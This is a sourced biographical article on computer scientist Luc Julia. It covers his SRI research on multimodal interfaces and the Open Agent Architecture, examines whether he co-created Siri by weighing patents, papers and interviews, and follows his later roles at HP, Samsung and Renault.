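# Luc Julia: career from SRI International and Siri to Samsung and Renault

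## Education and research at SRI International

Luc Julia is a French-American computer scientist, born in Toulouse in January 1966, who has spent much of his career developing ways for people to use computers by speaking, writing and pointing. In 1994 he joined SRI International, a non-profit research institute in Menlo Park, California. He later started companies in Silicon Valley and then held senior posts at Hewlett-Packard, Apple, Samsung and Renault. People in France know him mainly for his book *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist") and as a co-creator of Siri, although accounts differ on that credit.

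The dates in the table below come from several sources. Julia told part of the story himself in Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020). *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*, a 2021 notice from his old school, Télécom Paris, lists his degrees. The rest comes from the start-up magazine Maddyness, Zonebourse's financial database entry *Luc Julia*, and the speaker notes for two events, CECE's *Luc Julia* and Ingeniøren's *Luc Julia*. Speaker notes usually repeat what the speaker supplies, so they are reasonable evidence for dates but poor evidence for who invented what.

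| Years | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Year not given | Doctorate in computer science, École nationale supérieure des télécommunications, Paris | Télécom Paris |
| 1994 to 1999 or 2000 | Researcher at SRI International | Télécom Paris; Welcome to the Jungle |
| From 2000 | Start-ups, with posts at BravoBrava, Soliloquy Learning and Orb Networks | Welcome to the Jungle; Zonebourse |
| 2010 | Hewlett-Packard, chief technologist | Welcome to the Jungle; Ingeniøren |
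| 2011 to 2012 | Apple, work on Siri | Maddyness |
| 2012 to 2021 | Samsung, vice-president in charge of innovation, later chief technology officer | CECE; Welcome to the Jungle |
| April 2021 to around the end of 2025 | Renault, chief scientific officer | Ingeniøren for the start |

Julia earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in mathematics and computer science at Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris. He then earned a doctorate at the École nationale supérieure des télécommunications, the engineering school now called Télécom Paris. The school's notice doesn't include the title or year of his thesis. Two papers he wrote with Claudie Faure suggest what he was working on around the time he moved to California. One, from 1994, is about an agent-based architecture for a multimodal interface, and the other, from 1995, is about recognising and tidying up drawings made with an electronic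 pen. Both subjects recur throughout his work at SRI.

Julia told Welcome to the Jungle that he did his postdoctoral work "at MIT and Stanford". The MIT part rests on his own account. A biography from a 2022 computer graphics conference, ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives' *Dr. Luc Julia*, also says he went to MIT first, but it reads like text he supplied, so it adds little independent support. Télécom Paris says his career began at SRI in 1994 and doesn't mention MIT. A short stay at MIT before SRI would fit both versions.

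"Stanford" is probably a loose name for SRI. The ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives biography goes further and calls SRI "part of Stanford University", which was not true in any year Julia worked there. Stanford founded the institute in 1946 as the Stanford Research Institute, but it has been independent since 1970, according to SRI International's *The Innovation Index*.

### Talking and pointing at a map

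At a conference in Eindhoven in May 1995, Julia and his SRI colleague Adam Cheyer, later a co-founder of the company Siri, presented a travel planner that let users talk, write and draw on a map. Such a multimodal interface lets a person combine several kinds of input in one request. Circling one hotel among many on a map is quicker than describing it, but a condition such as "only hotels with a pool" needs words. Researchers had combined pointing and speech since at least Richard Bolt's "put that there" system of 1980, and the travel planner was a more ambitious version of the idea.

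They built it on the Open Agent Architecture (OAA), SRI's framework in which many small programs, called agents, cooperate to answer one request. Julia did not originate the framework, which Cheyer, Philip Cohen and two others had described in March 1994. Moran, Cheyer, Julia and two colleagues wrote *Multimodal User Interfaces in the Open Agent Architecture* for a conference in January 1997, with Julia as third author. The paper explains how the parts fit together and credits Cohen, who led the project until August 1994, with many of the design decisions.

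The central program is called the facilitator. Each agent that joins the system registers with it, listing the tasks it can do and the words people use for them. An agent that needs something done sends a request to the facilitator, which breaks the request into parts and passes each part to an agent able to handle it. Because the requesting agent does not have to specify which agents do the work, a programmer can swap one speech recogniser for another, or add a database while the system is running, without changing the other agents. Moran and colleagues used three language-understanding programs in this way, with a simple one while the vocabulary was still changing and more capable ones as an application matured.

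Suppose a tourist planning a visit to San Francisco has been asking about one hotel. The tourist now says "Show me the distance from the hotel to here" and touches a sight on the map with the pen.

The user interface agent receives both signals. It sends the sound to a speech recogniser, which returns text, and a language program turns the text into a logical form, a structured statement of what the user wants. The pen data goes to two recognisers at once, one for handwriting and one for gestures, which compete to determine whether the tourist wrote a word or drew a gesture.

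The request still contains two unresolved references, "the hotel" and "here", which another program, the modality coordination agent, must resolve. The pen gesture supplies "here" but doesn't identify the hotel, so the agent searches the conversation for the one hotel that the earlier questions left in focus. The screen highlights whatever is in focus, so the tourist can see which hotel the system will use. If no hotel were in focus, the agent would wait two or three seconds, since some people point only after they finish speaking, and then ask the tourist which hotel they meant.

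The facilitator can now divide the work. Hotels and sights are in separate databases, each with its own agent, so two agents look up the two locations. If the locations come back in different formats, another agent reconciles them and computes the distance. The result appears on the map. *On Representing Salience and Reference in Multimodal Human-Computer Interaction*, by Kehler, Martin and colleagues, describes a later version for Toronto that answers this kind of request with a line and a number.

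Many of these components came from outside the group. Kehler and colleagues list ten or more agents, with speech recognition from Nuance or IBM and handwriting recognition from CIC. The gesture recogniser was SRI's own. It is the component most clearly linked to Julia, because the SRI papers refer readers to his 1995 paper with Faure for the full description. To define a gesture, a developer describes it by a few parameters, such as the number of directions in it or whether it has a broken segment. If a new gesture is too similar to an existing one, the developer adds a parameter that distinguishes them. As few as four parameters were usually enough for an application.

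Moran and colleagues report that this recogniser was more than 96% accurate and took under half a second on a 486 PC. They do not say how many people drew the gestures or how many kinds of gesture they tested. They give no other accuracy figure, including for the whole chain from speech to answer, and do not report whether people planned trips faster with the system than with a mouse and menus. They do acknowledge that the recognisers could not yet separate writing from drawing when a user mixed them in one set of strokes, and that users had trouble knowing what they were allowed to say.

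### What the architecture was good for

The better evidence for OAA is how often other projects adopted it. Its first application, an office assistant, had fourteen agents for tasks such as handling mail, calendars and telephones. A system for summarising Japanese conversations ran two copies of one speech agent, one for each speaker. The most striking case is CommandTalk, a spoken interface to a military simulator at the US Marine Corps base at Twentynine Palms, California. The simulator had roughly 500,000 lines of code, and the developers demonstrated basic spoken control within two weeks of receiving it. That was fast for the time, although all these reports come from the builders themselves and don't compare OAA with a rival method.

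In a more everyday example from the paper, one unidentified author was looking for a house in a tight rental market and typed a request to be notified immediately of anything in Menlo Park under $1,800. The request set a trigger, a standing instruction that runs when a condition is met. An agent regularly scanned the listings of three online newspapers. When it found a match, other agents used the author's calendar to work out where he was and found a telephone number for the room. They called it, asked for a password and played the advertisement aloud, and he got the house.

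OAA's weak point was the facilitator. Agents could also message each other directly, but SRI's applications made little use of this, so heavy traffic between agents could clog the facilitator. Moran and colleagues call this a major limitation. It hardly mattered when people were asking questions at human speed. In CommandTalk, the simulator's parts exchanged messages constantly, so the developers kept that traffic on a separate channel and connected the simulator to the facilitator as a single agent.

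In 1996 Julia, Cheyer, the roboticist Kurt Konolige and Didier Guzzoni of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology demonstrated the architecture more publicly by using it in the robot contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In their event a robot had to start in a director's office, find out which of two conference rooms was empty, tell two professors where and when to meet, and report back to the director. Speed earned points, and the team's plan, according to *Many Robots Make Short Work* by Guzzoni, Cheyer and colleagues, was simply to use more robots. Two small Pioneer robots searched the building while a third robot stayed with the director and made the final announcement. The team worried that leaving one robot behind as a telephone stretched the rules, so they cleared it with the judges first.

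They finished the final in 4 minutes 30 seconds. They estimated that the nearest rival would need close to ten minutes, and according to Moran and colleagues the other teams ran single robots, so most of the margin probably came from having two robots search. OAA made it easy to add the second robot, but the contest did not test it against another way of coordinating robots. The team wrote the strategy by hand as a set of states and transitions because they had no adequate theory for generating one automatically. To detect people, they trained the cameras to pick out the colour red and hoped that the judges would wear it.

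The preliminary rounds went less smoothly. One Pioneer fell while the team was packing, and the manufacturer lent them a replacement. The route planner sent robots through rooms with two doors, where they tended to lose track of their position. A person then had to tell the system where the robot was or draw a cross on the map for its position and an arrow for its heading. This was a practical use of Julia's line of work, although the team's report does not list who did what. *Robots in a Distributed Agent System*, a 1998 follow-up by Guzzoni, Konolige and colleagues, extends the idea by having the gesture agent turn a user's rough sketch of a floor plan into a structured map for the robots.

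### Watching people use it

The map planner's designers devised its rules for combining speech and pen. To see what other people would do, the group ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants believe they are using an automatic system while a hidden person, the wizard, produces some or all of its responses. In this study, the wizard used the real planner. Participants saw only a map and could write, draw or speak as they liked. The wizard saw their input on a shared display and responded by whatever means was fastest, including menus, voice and pen. Each session therefore recorded both a newcomer working without constraints and an expert making heavy use of the actual software.

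Participants planned activities around a business trip to Toronto. They planned one half-day using only speech, another using only a pen, and two more using any mixture of the two. Then a telephone rang, and an experimenter on the line asked for directions from a hotel to a restaurant, which participants had to work out with the system. The session took about 40 minutes on average. Of 25 planned participants, 17 had finished when Kehler and colleagues wrote their 1998 report, and the analysis covers ten of them.

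The study examined how people refer to things. In ordinary conversation, the choice between "it", "this" and "the museum" gives information about what the speaker has in mind, and linguists had built theories on those differences. The ten sessions contained 174 referring expressions in requests for information. In 67 of them, the user gestured at the object while giving the command. In 38, the user didn't mention the object in words, as when someone with a hotel selected just said "Information". Of those 38, 14 came with a gesture.

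Kehler's group found that they could identify what the user meant in every case without considering which kind of expression the user had chosen. They first ruled out any object that didn't fit the user's words. If only one museum was visible, for example, "the museum" meant that one. They then chose the object the user had gestured at or, if there was no gesture, the one currently selected. In 36 cases, people used a full name for an object that was already selected and had just been mentioned, where "it" would have been enough, perhaps because they doubted that a computer would understand.

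Kehler and colleagues acknowledged that their result was weaker than it sounds. In an earlier Dutch study, Huls, Bos and Claassen had resolved all 125 test expressions with a more elaborate scoring method, but picking the most recent suitable object got 119 of them right. The success of such a crude method shows that the problem was easy. Kehler and colleagues suspected that hotel-and-museum tasks were too simple to bring out the full range of language, and planned a firefighting scenario with a changing three-dimensional terrain. They also drew up their rule after looking at the same ten sessions it explains, so it was still unknown whether the rule would work for new users.

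### The Nuance claim

Biographies often connect Julia's years at SRI with the creation of Nuance Communications, the dominant company in speech recognition for about a decade, but their accounts of his role differ. Télécom Paris says he took part in the launch. The ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives and Prairie Institute's *JULIA Luc* say he was "involved in the creation" of the company. Zonebourse and Cyber Security Speakers' *Luc Julia* call him a co-founder.

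Nuance Communications' early documents suggest that people other than Julia founded the company. Its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2000), dates the founding to 1994 and the incorporation in California to July of that year. Ronald Croen, a co-founder, became president that month, after advising SRI for about a year on how to commercialise its speech recognition, according to The Wall Street Transcript's *Ronald Croen*. He launched the company with three SRI researchers, according to the podcast notes *Ron Croen, Founding CEO of Nuance* (2019). The technology came from SRI's Speech Technology and Research Laboratory. SRI International's *75 years of innovation speech recognition* traces the firm, at first called Corona Corporation, to that laboratory. SRI licensed its speech patents, copyrights and know-how to Corona in a *License Agreement* (1994) dated 20 December.

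It seems unlikely that Julia was one of the three researchers. He arrived at SRI only in the year of the founding, while the speech laboratory had published its recogniser, DECIPHER, in 1990 under five other names. Stronger evidence comes from a 1997 paper that Julia co-signed, in which Moran and colleagues describe Nuance as a commercial spin-off from "another laboratory in our organization" and treat its recogniser as one of several products they had tried. Julia also seemed to describe the founding as other people's decision when he told Welcome to the Jungle that "some people at the lab" decided to create a company. He then turned to his own work on multimodality.

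Calling Julia a "co-founder" of Nuance therefore looks wrong. The claim that he was "involved in the creation" is harder to refute because it is vague. Nuance's first offices had the same street address as SRI, and an early user of the recogniser like Julia might well have helped the new company in some way. But none of the 1990s documents described here mentions him having a role in founding it.

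### The Computer Human Interaction Center

Julia helped start the Computer Human Interaction Center (CHIC), a laboratory within SRI for turning interface research into products. Accounts of his role differ. Télécom Paris writes that he created it, while Motivational Speakers Agency's *Luc Julia* describes him as co-founder and director. He told Welcome to the Jungle that "we launched CHIC" because their work was more applied than that of the rest of the group. In the same period, he and his colleagues were working on the Assistant, a project for finding online information by voice, which he regards as the origin of Siri.

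He left in 1999, by his own recollection. By then he thought the technology was good enough for start-ups, and the early web had made it easy to test products on real people by putting them online.

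## Did Luc Julia co-create Siri?

In 2025, critics of Julia's CV questioned whether he co-created Siri. The answer depends on what one means by Siri, because people use the name for a start-up's iPhone app, for the assistant Apple built from it, and loosely for the SRI research behind both.

Julia worked on the research, which began with the Assistant in 1997. The app came from Siri Inc., founded in 2007 by Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber. They released it in 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later, according to MacRumors' *Last Siri Co-Founder, Tom Gruber, Retires From Apple*. Weber's *Secrets of Siri* gives an estimated price of $200 million. Julia had no role in Siri Inc. Apple released its version of Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, and Julia directed work on it for about ten months in 2011 and 2012.

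### The Assistant

Julia told Welcome to the Jungle that the Assistant began when he and his colleagues wanted to see whether people could find things online by speaking. This was in 1997, when the public web was growing and Google didn't exist yet. He gave this account in an interview 23 years later, but the group's papers and patents show that they were working on this problem.

The idea of a computer assistant predates the SRI group's Assistant. In Apple's 1987 concept film *Knowledge Navigator*, a professor chats with an on-screen assistant that arranges his day. Any credit for the Assistant therefore has to rest on what the SRI group built rather than on the idea.

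Julia's contribution is clearest in the travel planner that he and Cheyer presented in 1995. Their chapter in Bunt, Beun and Borghuis's *Multimodal Human-Computer Communication* (1998) describes the planner as built from OAA and TAPAGE, a system for drawing and correcting tables by pen and voice. The chapter traces TAPAGE to Julia's work with Claudie Faure in France. TAPAGE had a small agent for each kind of signal and a central program that sorted their results into the slots of a command, checked that each was the right type, and asked the user for anything missing.

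TAPAGE could handle only short commands made of a verb and an object, and its core was fixed. OAA could already take English requests and send them to many databases, but it couldn't combine speech with pen gestures. Each system supplied what the other lacked, so it's fair to call Julia a co-creator of the planner.

It was also a lot like a later phone assistant. It could run on a small handheld computer, linked by modem to a server that did the speech recognition, language processing and database work. A user could ask for French restaurants within a mile of a hotel, and the answer to a spoken request came three to five seconds after the user stopped talking. Siri also relied on servers, and Weber says it could understand requests such as one for a good place to eat nearby. But anyone designing a voice assistant for a weak handheld would probably have put the heavy computing on another machine.

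The best independent support for Julia comes from Weber, a curator at the Computer History Museum who interviewed Siri Inc.'s founders in 2013 and has no obvious stake in promoting Julia. Weber writes that Siri came out of decades of research by Cheyer, Didier Guzzoni, David Martin, Julia and others, at SRI and elsewhere.

Cheyer has also recommended Julia in writing. The speakers' agency SpeakOut prints a testimonial signed "Adam, Co-founder of Siri", which praises Julia's programming speed and leadership and ends with "my highest possible recommendation". The testimonial is undated, appears on a page meant to sell bookings, and mentions Siri only in the signature. It is good evidence that Cheyer admired Julia, and it fits Julia's story that Cheyer later asked him to come to Apple, but Cheyer doesn't call him a co-creator of Siri in it.

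### The patents

Cyber Security Speakers credits Julia with co-authoring Siri's "core patents", and Maddyness wrote that in 1997 he created the patents that became Siri ten years later. He is an inventor on at least four SRI patents from this period. Three of them concern finding information by voice, and his co-inventors on those are Cheyer, Christine Halverson and Dimitris Voutsas.

*Navigating network-based electronic information using spoken input with multimodal error feedback* (2004) is the most detailed of the three. In an example from Halverson and colleagues, a viewer asks for a Western directed by Clint Eastwood. The system converts the speech to text, interprets it and builds a database query. If the speech could be either "Eastwood" or "Easter", or if several films fit the request, the system can offer a menu. It then refines the query and returns the result.

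*System, method, and article of manufacture for agent-based navigation* (2003) covers the same kind of search carried out by agents under a facilitator. *Mobile navigation of network-based electronic information using spoken input* (2004) covers a search that starts from a portable remote control or a set-top box.

The patent closest to a modern assistant is *Using a community of distributed electronic agents*, which names only Cheyer and Julia as inventors. It applies OAA to people working in a car, an aeroplane seat or a meeting. Its first claim, which the patent-data firm RPX reproduces, requires an agent that can find the user's location. Another claim covers a trigger that makes the system offer directions when a condition is met.

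| US patent | Subject | Inventors | Filed | Delaware ruling, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,851,115 | OAA itself | Cheyer, Martin | 5 January 1999 | Eligible |
| 6,742,021 | Voice search with clarification | Halverson, Julia, Voutsas, Cheyer | Before 30 June 2000 | Ineligible |
| 6,523,061 | Voice search through agents | Halverson, Julia, Voutsas, Cheyer | 30 June 2000 | Ineligible |
| 6,757,718 | Voice search from a remote control or set-top box | Halverson, Julia, Voutsas, Cheyer | 30 June 2000 | Ineligible |
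| 7,036,128 | Agents for a mobile user | Cheyer, Julia | 9 August 2000 | Eligible |

The dates don't fit the Maddyness version. SRI filed three of Julia's four patents in the summer of 2000 and the other a little earlier, judging by its application number, which is lower than those of the two filed on 30 June. The patents claim priority from 5 January 1999, which means they rely on that date to show that at least part of their content was new. But that is the date of the OAA application, *Software-Based Architecture for Communication and Cooperation Among Distributed Electronic Agents* (1999), whose inventors are Cheyer and Martin. Julia may well have had the idea of voice search in 1997, but the patents came later.

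SRI eventually transferred the patents to a company called IPA Technologies, which sued Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. US law doesn't allow a patent on an abstract idea unless the claims add something inventive. In March 2018 the US District Court for the District of Delaware held in *IPA Technologies, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* that the first claim of each voice-search patent failed this test. Judge Richard Andrews thought the claims were so broad that they covered any method of searching a database by spoken request. In his second *IPA Technologies* opinion (2019) he extended the ruling to every claim in the three patents. He noted that the inventors had told readers to use commercial speech recognisers and had assumed that a skilled engineer would already know how to build the query.

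Andrews was deciding whether the claims qualified for a patent, not who invented what. Still, his reasoning weakens the "core patents" description. The three patents show that by 2000 Julia and his colleagues wanted something like Siri, but they describe few specific methods that Siri's developers could have used.

Andrews let the Cheyer and Julia patent stand, however, because it set out a particular software architecture, although much of that architecture, including the facilitator and the register of agents, was OAA's. In October 2021 he found that Amazon's Alexa didn't infringe the patents still in that suit, according to Law360's *IPA Technologies Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc. et al*. A jury awarded IPA $242 million in May 2024 over Microsoft's assistant Cortana, but Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Owes $242 Million for Cortana Patent Infringement* (2024) identifies the patent as 7,069,560, which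 isn't one of Julia's. Microsoft said it would appeal.

### CALO, Active and the company

Much of what turned the research into Siri happened after Julia left SRI.

SRI led CALO, short for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Guzzoni, who had been on the 1996 robot team with Julia and Cheyer, joined SRI in 1997 and returned to Lausanne in 2004 for a doctorate. His thesis was about Active, a platform he developed with SRI for building intelligent applications. The first Siri prototype ran on Active, and Guzzoni became Siri Inc.'s chief scientist.

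Active changed how the parts of an assistant fit together by using active ontologies. An ontology maps the concepts in a subject and the links between them. For instance, a restaurant has a location and a type of food, and a booking has a time and a number of people. An ontology normally just stores information, but in an active ontology the concepts also carry processing rules. Words in a request can activate the concepts they match, and those concepts pass their results along until the system has a complete command. Weber describes the result as a single framework in which developers could create AI modules and make them work together.

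Siri kept the general approach of the 1990s design, in which a person makes a request in ordinary language and software works out what it involves and passes the work to services that can do it. Even this approach came mostly from OAA, which Julia helped to extend but didn't originate. His more distinctive contributions, pen gestures and the combination of pen with speech, weren't central to Siri, which people mainly talked to. Active's ontologies took over much of the interpretation and coordination of requests.

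Siri Inc. also had to turn this into a product people would use and someone would pay for. Its founders planned to take a commission on transactions such as hotel bookings made through the assistant. By Julia's count, their version connected to about 17 services.

Later patents fit this history. US patent 8,677,377, on building "an intelligent automated assistant", belongs to Apple and names Cheyer and Guzzoni as inventors.

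Julia told Welcome to the Jungle in 2020 that Cheyer created the Siri company and that "I wasn't part of it", because he was busy with other companies. The article's headline nevertheless says he co-created Siri. MacRumors uses "creators" more narrowly, to mean the three founders. When Gruber retired, it reported that none of the original Siri creators remained at Apple.

### Babak Hodjat and the word "co-creator"

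Julia isn't the only person outside the company to get this kind of credit. Briefly's *A co-creator of the tech behind Siri gives his take*, a summary of a Business Insider article, is about another computer scientist, Babak Hodjat. In the late 1990s he was chief technology officer of Dejima, a start-up he had founded with friends from Kyushu University in Japan. Dejima patented agent technology that became part of the basis for CALO.

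Hodjat knew Julia's work. In their 1998 paper *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture*, Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya redesigned a simplified version of the Cheyer and Julia map as their main example. They considered a user who draws an arrow on the map. The arrow alone might mean "move the map this way", but if the user then adds "Tell me about this hotel", it probably points at a hotel.

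In OAA, facilitators direct a request like this to the right agents. Hodjat and his co-authors thought OAA concentrated too much work in the facilitators and didn't explicitly provide for learning. In their design, every agent had its own address book and decided whether to handle a request or pass it on. Several agents could suggest an answer, and an output agent picked one. A feedback agent then used the user's reaction, such as repeating the command, to judge how well the choice had worked, and the agents adjusted their routing. Hodjat and his co-authors conceded that OAA could do much the same if someone added learning to each facilitator.

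The paper is decent evidence that other researchers took the map planner seriously. It also shows how loosely people assign credit for Siri. Hodjat's group rejected the central mechanism of the design Julia had worked on, yet people describe both men as co-creators of Siri or its technology. If contributing ideas to the research before Siri is enough to make someone a co-creator, then Martin, Hodjat's co-author Christopher Savoie and many of the people who worked on CALO also qualify.

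Julia's claim is stronger than Hodjat's in some ways, because he worked directly with a future Siri founder for years and later worked on Siri itself. But Hodjat's technology reportedly made its way into CALO, while Julia is connected to CALO through OAA and his former colleagues at SRI.

### Directing Siri at Apple

Julia said Cheyer asked him to come back after Apple bought the company, because the Assistant was "our baby". SlashGear's *Apple's former Siri chief now building SAMI for Samsung* reported in 2013 that he had been director of Siri for about ten months and had left Apple the year before.

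That puts his start between about March 2011 and February 2012. Apple launched Siri in October 2011, so he could have joined either before the launch or just after it. Julia's description of planning for a huge new audience suggests that he arrived before.

In November 2013 several outlets described Julia as the former chief of Siri, but not everyone believed he had run it. TahawulTech's *Apple's Siri chief now building connected device platform at Samsung* called him the engineer who "oversaw development" of the technology, and AppleInsider's *Former director of Siri now working with Samsung on 'internet of things'* said he had been in charge of developing it. These look like versions of one IDG News report, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. A reader who commented under The Loop's *Apple's Siri chief moves to Samsung* (2013) dismissed the story, saying that no personal source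 could confirm it. The same comment quoted the Apple reporter Mark Gurman, who had pointed out that Bill Stasior was the head of Siri and was still at Apple.

Gurman was objecting to the idea that Apple's current Siri chief had just quit. Julia could still have been director in 2012 even if Stasior was in charge in late 2013. "Director" is also a job title at Apple and doesn't necessarily mean the most senior person on a product. Julia appears to have held a director's post on Siri, but its exact place in the hierarchy is unclear.

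Julia describes a larger role for himself. He told Welcome to the Jungle that he was in charge of "everything on the Siri side", though he didn't say how many people he managed. Much of the job was building the back end, the servers and software that do the work a phone can't. According to Julia, Siri Inc. had about 150,000 users, few enough to serve from a machine at home, and Apple was planning for 300 million. He said Apple's big iTunes systems mainly stored files, while Siri needed a lot of computing power and had to answer quickly. His team knew what architecture they wanted, but they had to buy the servers and data centres and build it from scratch.

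Apple launched Siri on a single phone model, so the 300 million was presumably the number of users the system would eventually need to handle rather than its audience at launch. The investment firm Daphni promoted a podcast with Julia by claiming that Siri went from nothing to 500 million users within a year, which is very hard to believe for the same reason.

Julia also remembered Apple as cautious. He said that its version launched with about five services instead of the start-up's 17, and that adding more meant finding partners, which Apple didn't always like. Weber likewise writes that Apple built only part of what the founders had in mind. If Julia's account of the back end is right, he did important work on the Siri that millions of people used. But by then the founders had already created the product and Apple had bought it.

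### Which title fits

Julia was not a co-founder of Siri. Daphni described him as one, alongside Cheyer, but the company had three founders, and Julia has said he wasn't involved.

The documents support the claim that Julia was one of several people who created the Assistant, and that this research contributed to Siri. "Co-creator of Siri" is misleading on its own, because most readers will take it to mean the product. "Co-creator of the Siri technology", from the Renault announcement published by Télécom Paris, is better but still implies that the technology was mostly in place when he left SRI.

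PYMNTS's *Siri's Original Co-Designer Says Apple's 'Fear of Not Being Perfect' Hampers Siri* (2025) calls him the "original co-designer". He co-designed the 1990s planner and says he helped design Apple's back end. The original Siri was the start-up's app, and the patents, the papers and his own interview do not credit him with helping to design it.

The best-supported title for Julia is "Director of Siri at Apple," as long as it is given with the dates he held it, about ten months ending in 2012.

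## Hewlett-Packard, Samsung and Renault

Julia divides his career into ten years of research, ten of start-ups and ten in large companies. He told Maddyness that Orb Networks was the start-up he was proudest of. He was its chief technology officer, according to the speakers' agency SpeakOut.

Orb let people use a device away from home to play music and video stored on their home computer. Phones in the 2000s had little storage and could play few kinds of file, so Orb's software on the home computer found the file, converted it into a form the phone could handle and streamed it over the internet. The SRI travel planner had split the work in a similar way.

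Julia calls this "play shifting" and says that Orb did it first and that 13 million "geeks" used it. He didn't say whether the 13 million were regular users or everyone who had ever signed up, and for a free download the two numbers can differ greatly.

### Connected printers at Hewlett-Packard

Julia became chief technologist at Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 2010. He told Welcome to the Jungle that on his first day the company gave him 250 engineers, about ten times as many as he was used to managing. They worked by the "waterfall" method, planning six months ahead and then building to the plan. He moved them to Agile, in which a team builds software in short rounds and revises the plan after each one. He said that getting 250 people to change their habits was a challenge in itself.

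Their main product was ePrint. Printing normally required a driver, a program that translates a document into instructions for one model of printer, and most phones had no drivers. An ePrint printer had its own internet connection and email address. Someone with only a phone could email a document to the printer, even from another city. HP's servers converted the document into something the printer could use, and the printer downloaded the result.

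Julia called these "the first connected printers" and said HP sold "something like 80 million in the first year". Offices had long used printers on local networks, so "first" makes sense only for printers that people could reach directly over the internet. The sales figure is harder to accept, because it works out at more than 1.5 million printers a week for a new kind of product. Julia had also moved to Apple by some point in 2011, so he can't have been at HP for much of the sales period. He may have been remembering a total that HP reached later.

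Julia gave both numbers from memory a decade later, and neither has been confirmed. A team of 250 is unremarkable for a company of HP's size, but any account of his career that cites the 80 million should attribute the figure to him.

### Samsung and the connected home

After working on Siri at Apple, Julia worked at Samsung from 2012 until early 2021, according to ActuIA, a French news site on artificial intelligence. Ingeniøren lists him as chief technology officer and vice-president of innovation from 2012 to 2017, and then as technical director and senior vice-president. The change looks like a promotion to senior vice-president, and "technical director" is probably another translation of "chief technology officer".

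Sources differ on how much of Samsung he was responsible for. When Renault announced his appointment, it called him chief technology officer of Samsung Electronics, which suggests that he ran technology for the whole company. Welcome to the Jungle, which interviewed him while he still had the job, placed him at the Samsung Strategy and Innovation Center, and Maddyness described him as leading an innovation centre in California. The narrower description is more likely to be right.

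His main subject was the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects that send and receive data. Ingeniøren and SpeakOut trace this interest to SRI, where they credit his laboratory with the first connected refrigerator and smart car. Both pages are promotional, and "first" is hard to establish in either case.

In 2013 the press reported that he was building SAMI, a platform for connected devices that Samsung later renamed ARTIK Cloud. It was a way to connect devices from different companies, such as a lamp and a thermostat. Each device sends data in its maker's own format, often to its maker's own servers, so the two can't work together unless somebody connects them. Ten manufacturers would need 45 separate links to connect directly to one another, but only ten to connect through one central service.

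That service, ARTIK Cloud, held a description of the messages each type of device sent and used it to put incoming data into a common format. For example, when one company's sensor reported an open window, the cloud could convert the report, apply a rule set by the owner, and send a command to switch off another company's heater. Neither manufacturer had to know anything about the other. The facilitator in SRI's Open Agent Architecture had done much the same job, but ARTIK Cloud connected physical products in the home, made by rival firms.

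SpeakOut says the platform let "millions of devices" interact, but gives no source for the number. In a December 2020 interview with Welcome to the Jungle, Julia talked about SmartThings rather than ARTIK. He said that it had a cloud connecting Samsung devices with some from other makers, and that "we worked on that for 5 years". Samsung had bought SmartThings, a home-automation start-up, in 2014, which left it with overlapping services. In October 2017 it announced that it would merge ARTIK Cloud and the others into a single SmartThings Cloud. The ARTIK name faded, while SmartThings was still in use when Julia gave the interview. His work seems to have survived as part of the larger service.

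Samsung also acquired Viv Labs in October 2016. Two of Julia's former associates, Dag Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer, had founded the company with Chris Brigham after being two of the three founders of Siri Inc. Their assistant, Viv, was open to services from outside developers and could handle more complicated requests than Siri. That made it close to what Julia had wanted Siri to become at Apple.

There is no good evidence that Julia helped arrange Samsung's purchase of Viv, although he was a senior technical executive at the company and had known Cheyer for over twenty years. He didn't mention Viv when he described his Samsung years to Welcome to the Jungle, and it doesn't appear in his speaker biographies, which rarely leave out a credit. Samsung launched its Bixby assistant on the Galaxy S8 in 2017 without Viv's technology, and announced that October that the next version would include it.

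In 2017 Julia proposed to Samsung that he "do something for France" by setting up an artificial intelligence laboratory in Paris. It opened in June 2018. According to Ingeniøren, its purpose was to make everyday products smarter by defining "a new generation of objects", a broad aim that fits his other work at Samsung.

Julia's own reasons were mostly about hiring. He thought highly of French engineers and believed they had changed since he was a student, when they went straight from engineering school to a large company and stayed there. By 2020 he had heard that 60% of students at those schools wanted to found or join a start-up, and he believed this exposed them to more and made them more flexible. The 60% figure is hearsay, but his view helps explain why he was starting to build things in France again after 25 years in California.

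### Chief scientific officer at Renault

Renault announced Julia's appointment as chief scientific officer on 22 April 2021. Luca de Meo, then chief executive, wanted to turn Renault into "a tech company that integrates vehicles". Julia was to help its brands and departments plan and introduce new technology, and to spread a "Tech culture" through the company. He would also oversee research on artificial intelligence, connectivity, software and how drivers interact with cars. On 1 November 2023 he also became chief AI officer of Ampere, Renault's electric-car and software business, according to Ampere's biography of him.

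In practice the job was looser than that. "My mandate isn't fixed," Julia told the consultancy Capgemini in an interview titled *Rewiring today's factories to code tomorrow's cars*. He was free to bring software ideas into any department, and most of the effort went into factories and cars. The interview dates from about 2025, judging by his reference to the past four years of work.

Julia chose projects that could make a difference within months or that reused earlier work, and he was more likely to go ahead if his teams already had 60% of the pieces. Projects involving a car's hardware or core systems took 18 to 24 months. He joked that he wanted 90% of projects to fail but managed only about 70%, by which he meant projects he stopped within a year. They often failed because factory workers disliked the tools his team had built or found them too complicated, and rarely because of the technology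 itself.

This makes some sense, because a research group that never drops a project is probably attempting easy things. It also makes Julia's record at Renault hard to judge. If a cancelled project counts as a sign of ambition, neither success nor failure counts against the person running the programme. Julia also didn't list the 30% of projects that survived or say what they saved or earned.

Julia said Renault's development schedule and layers of management stood in his way. Renault fixes a car's hardware four or five years before launch, and its software had to follow the same schedule, so it could be out of date by the time anyone drove the car. HP's waterfall process had caused the same problem, but over months rather than years. In Renault's engineering department, up to seven layers of management separated the person in charge from the person writing the code.

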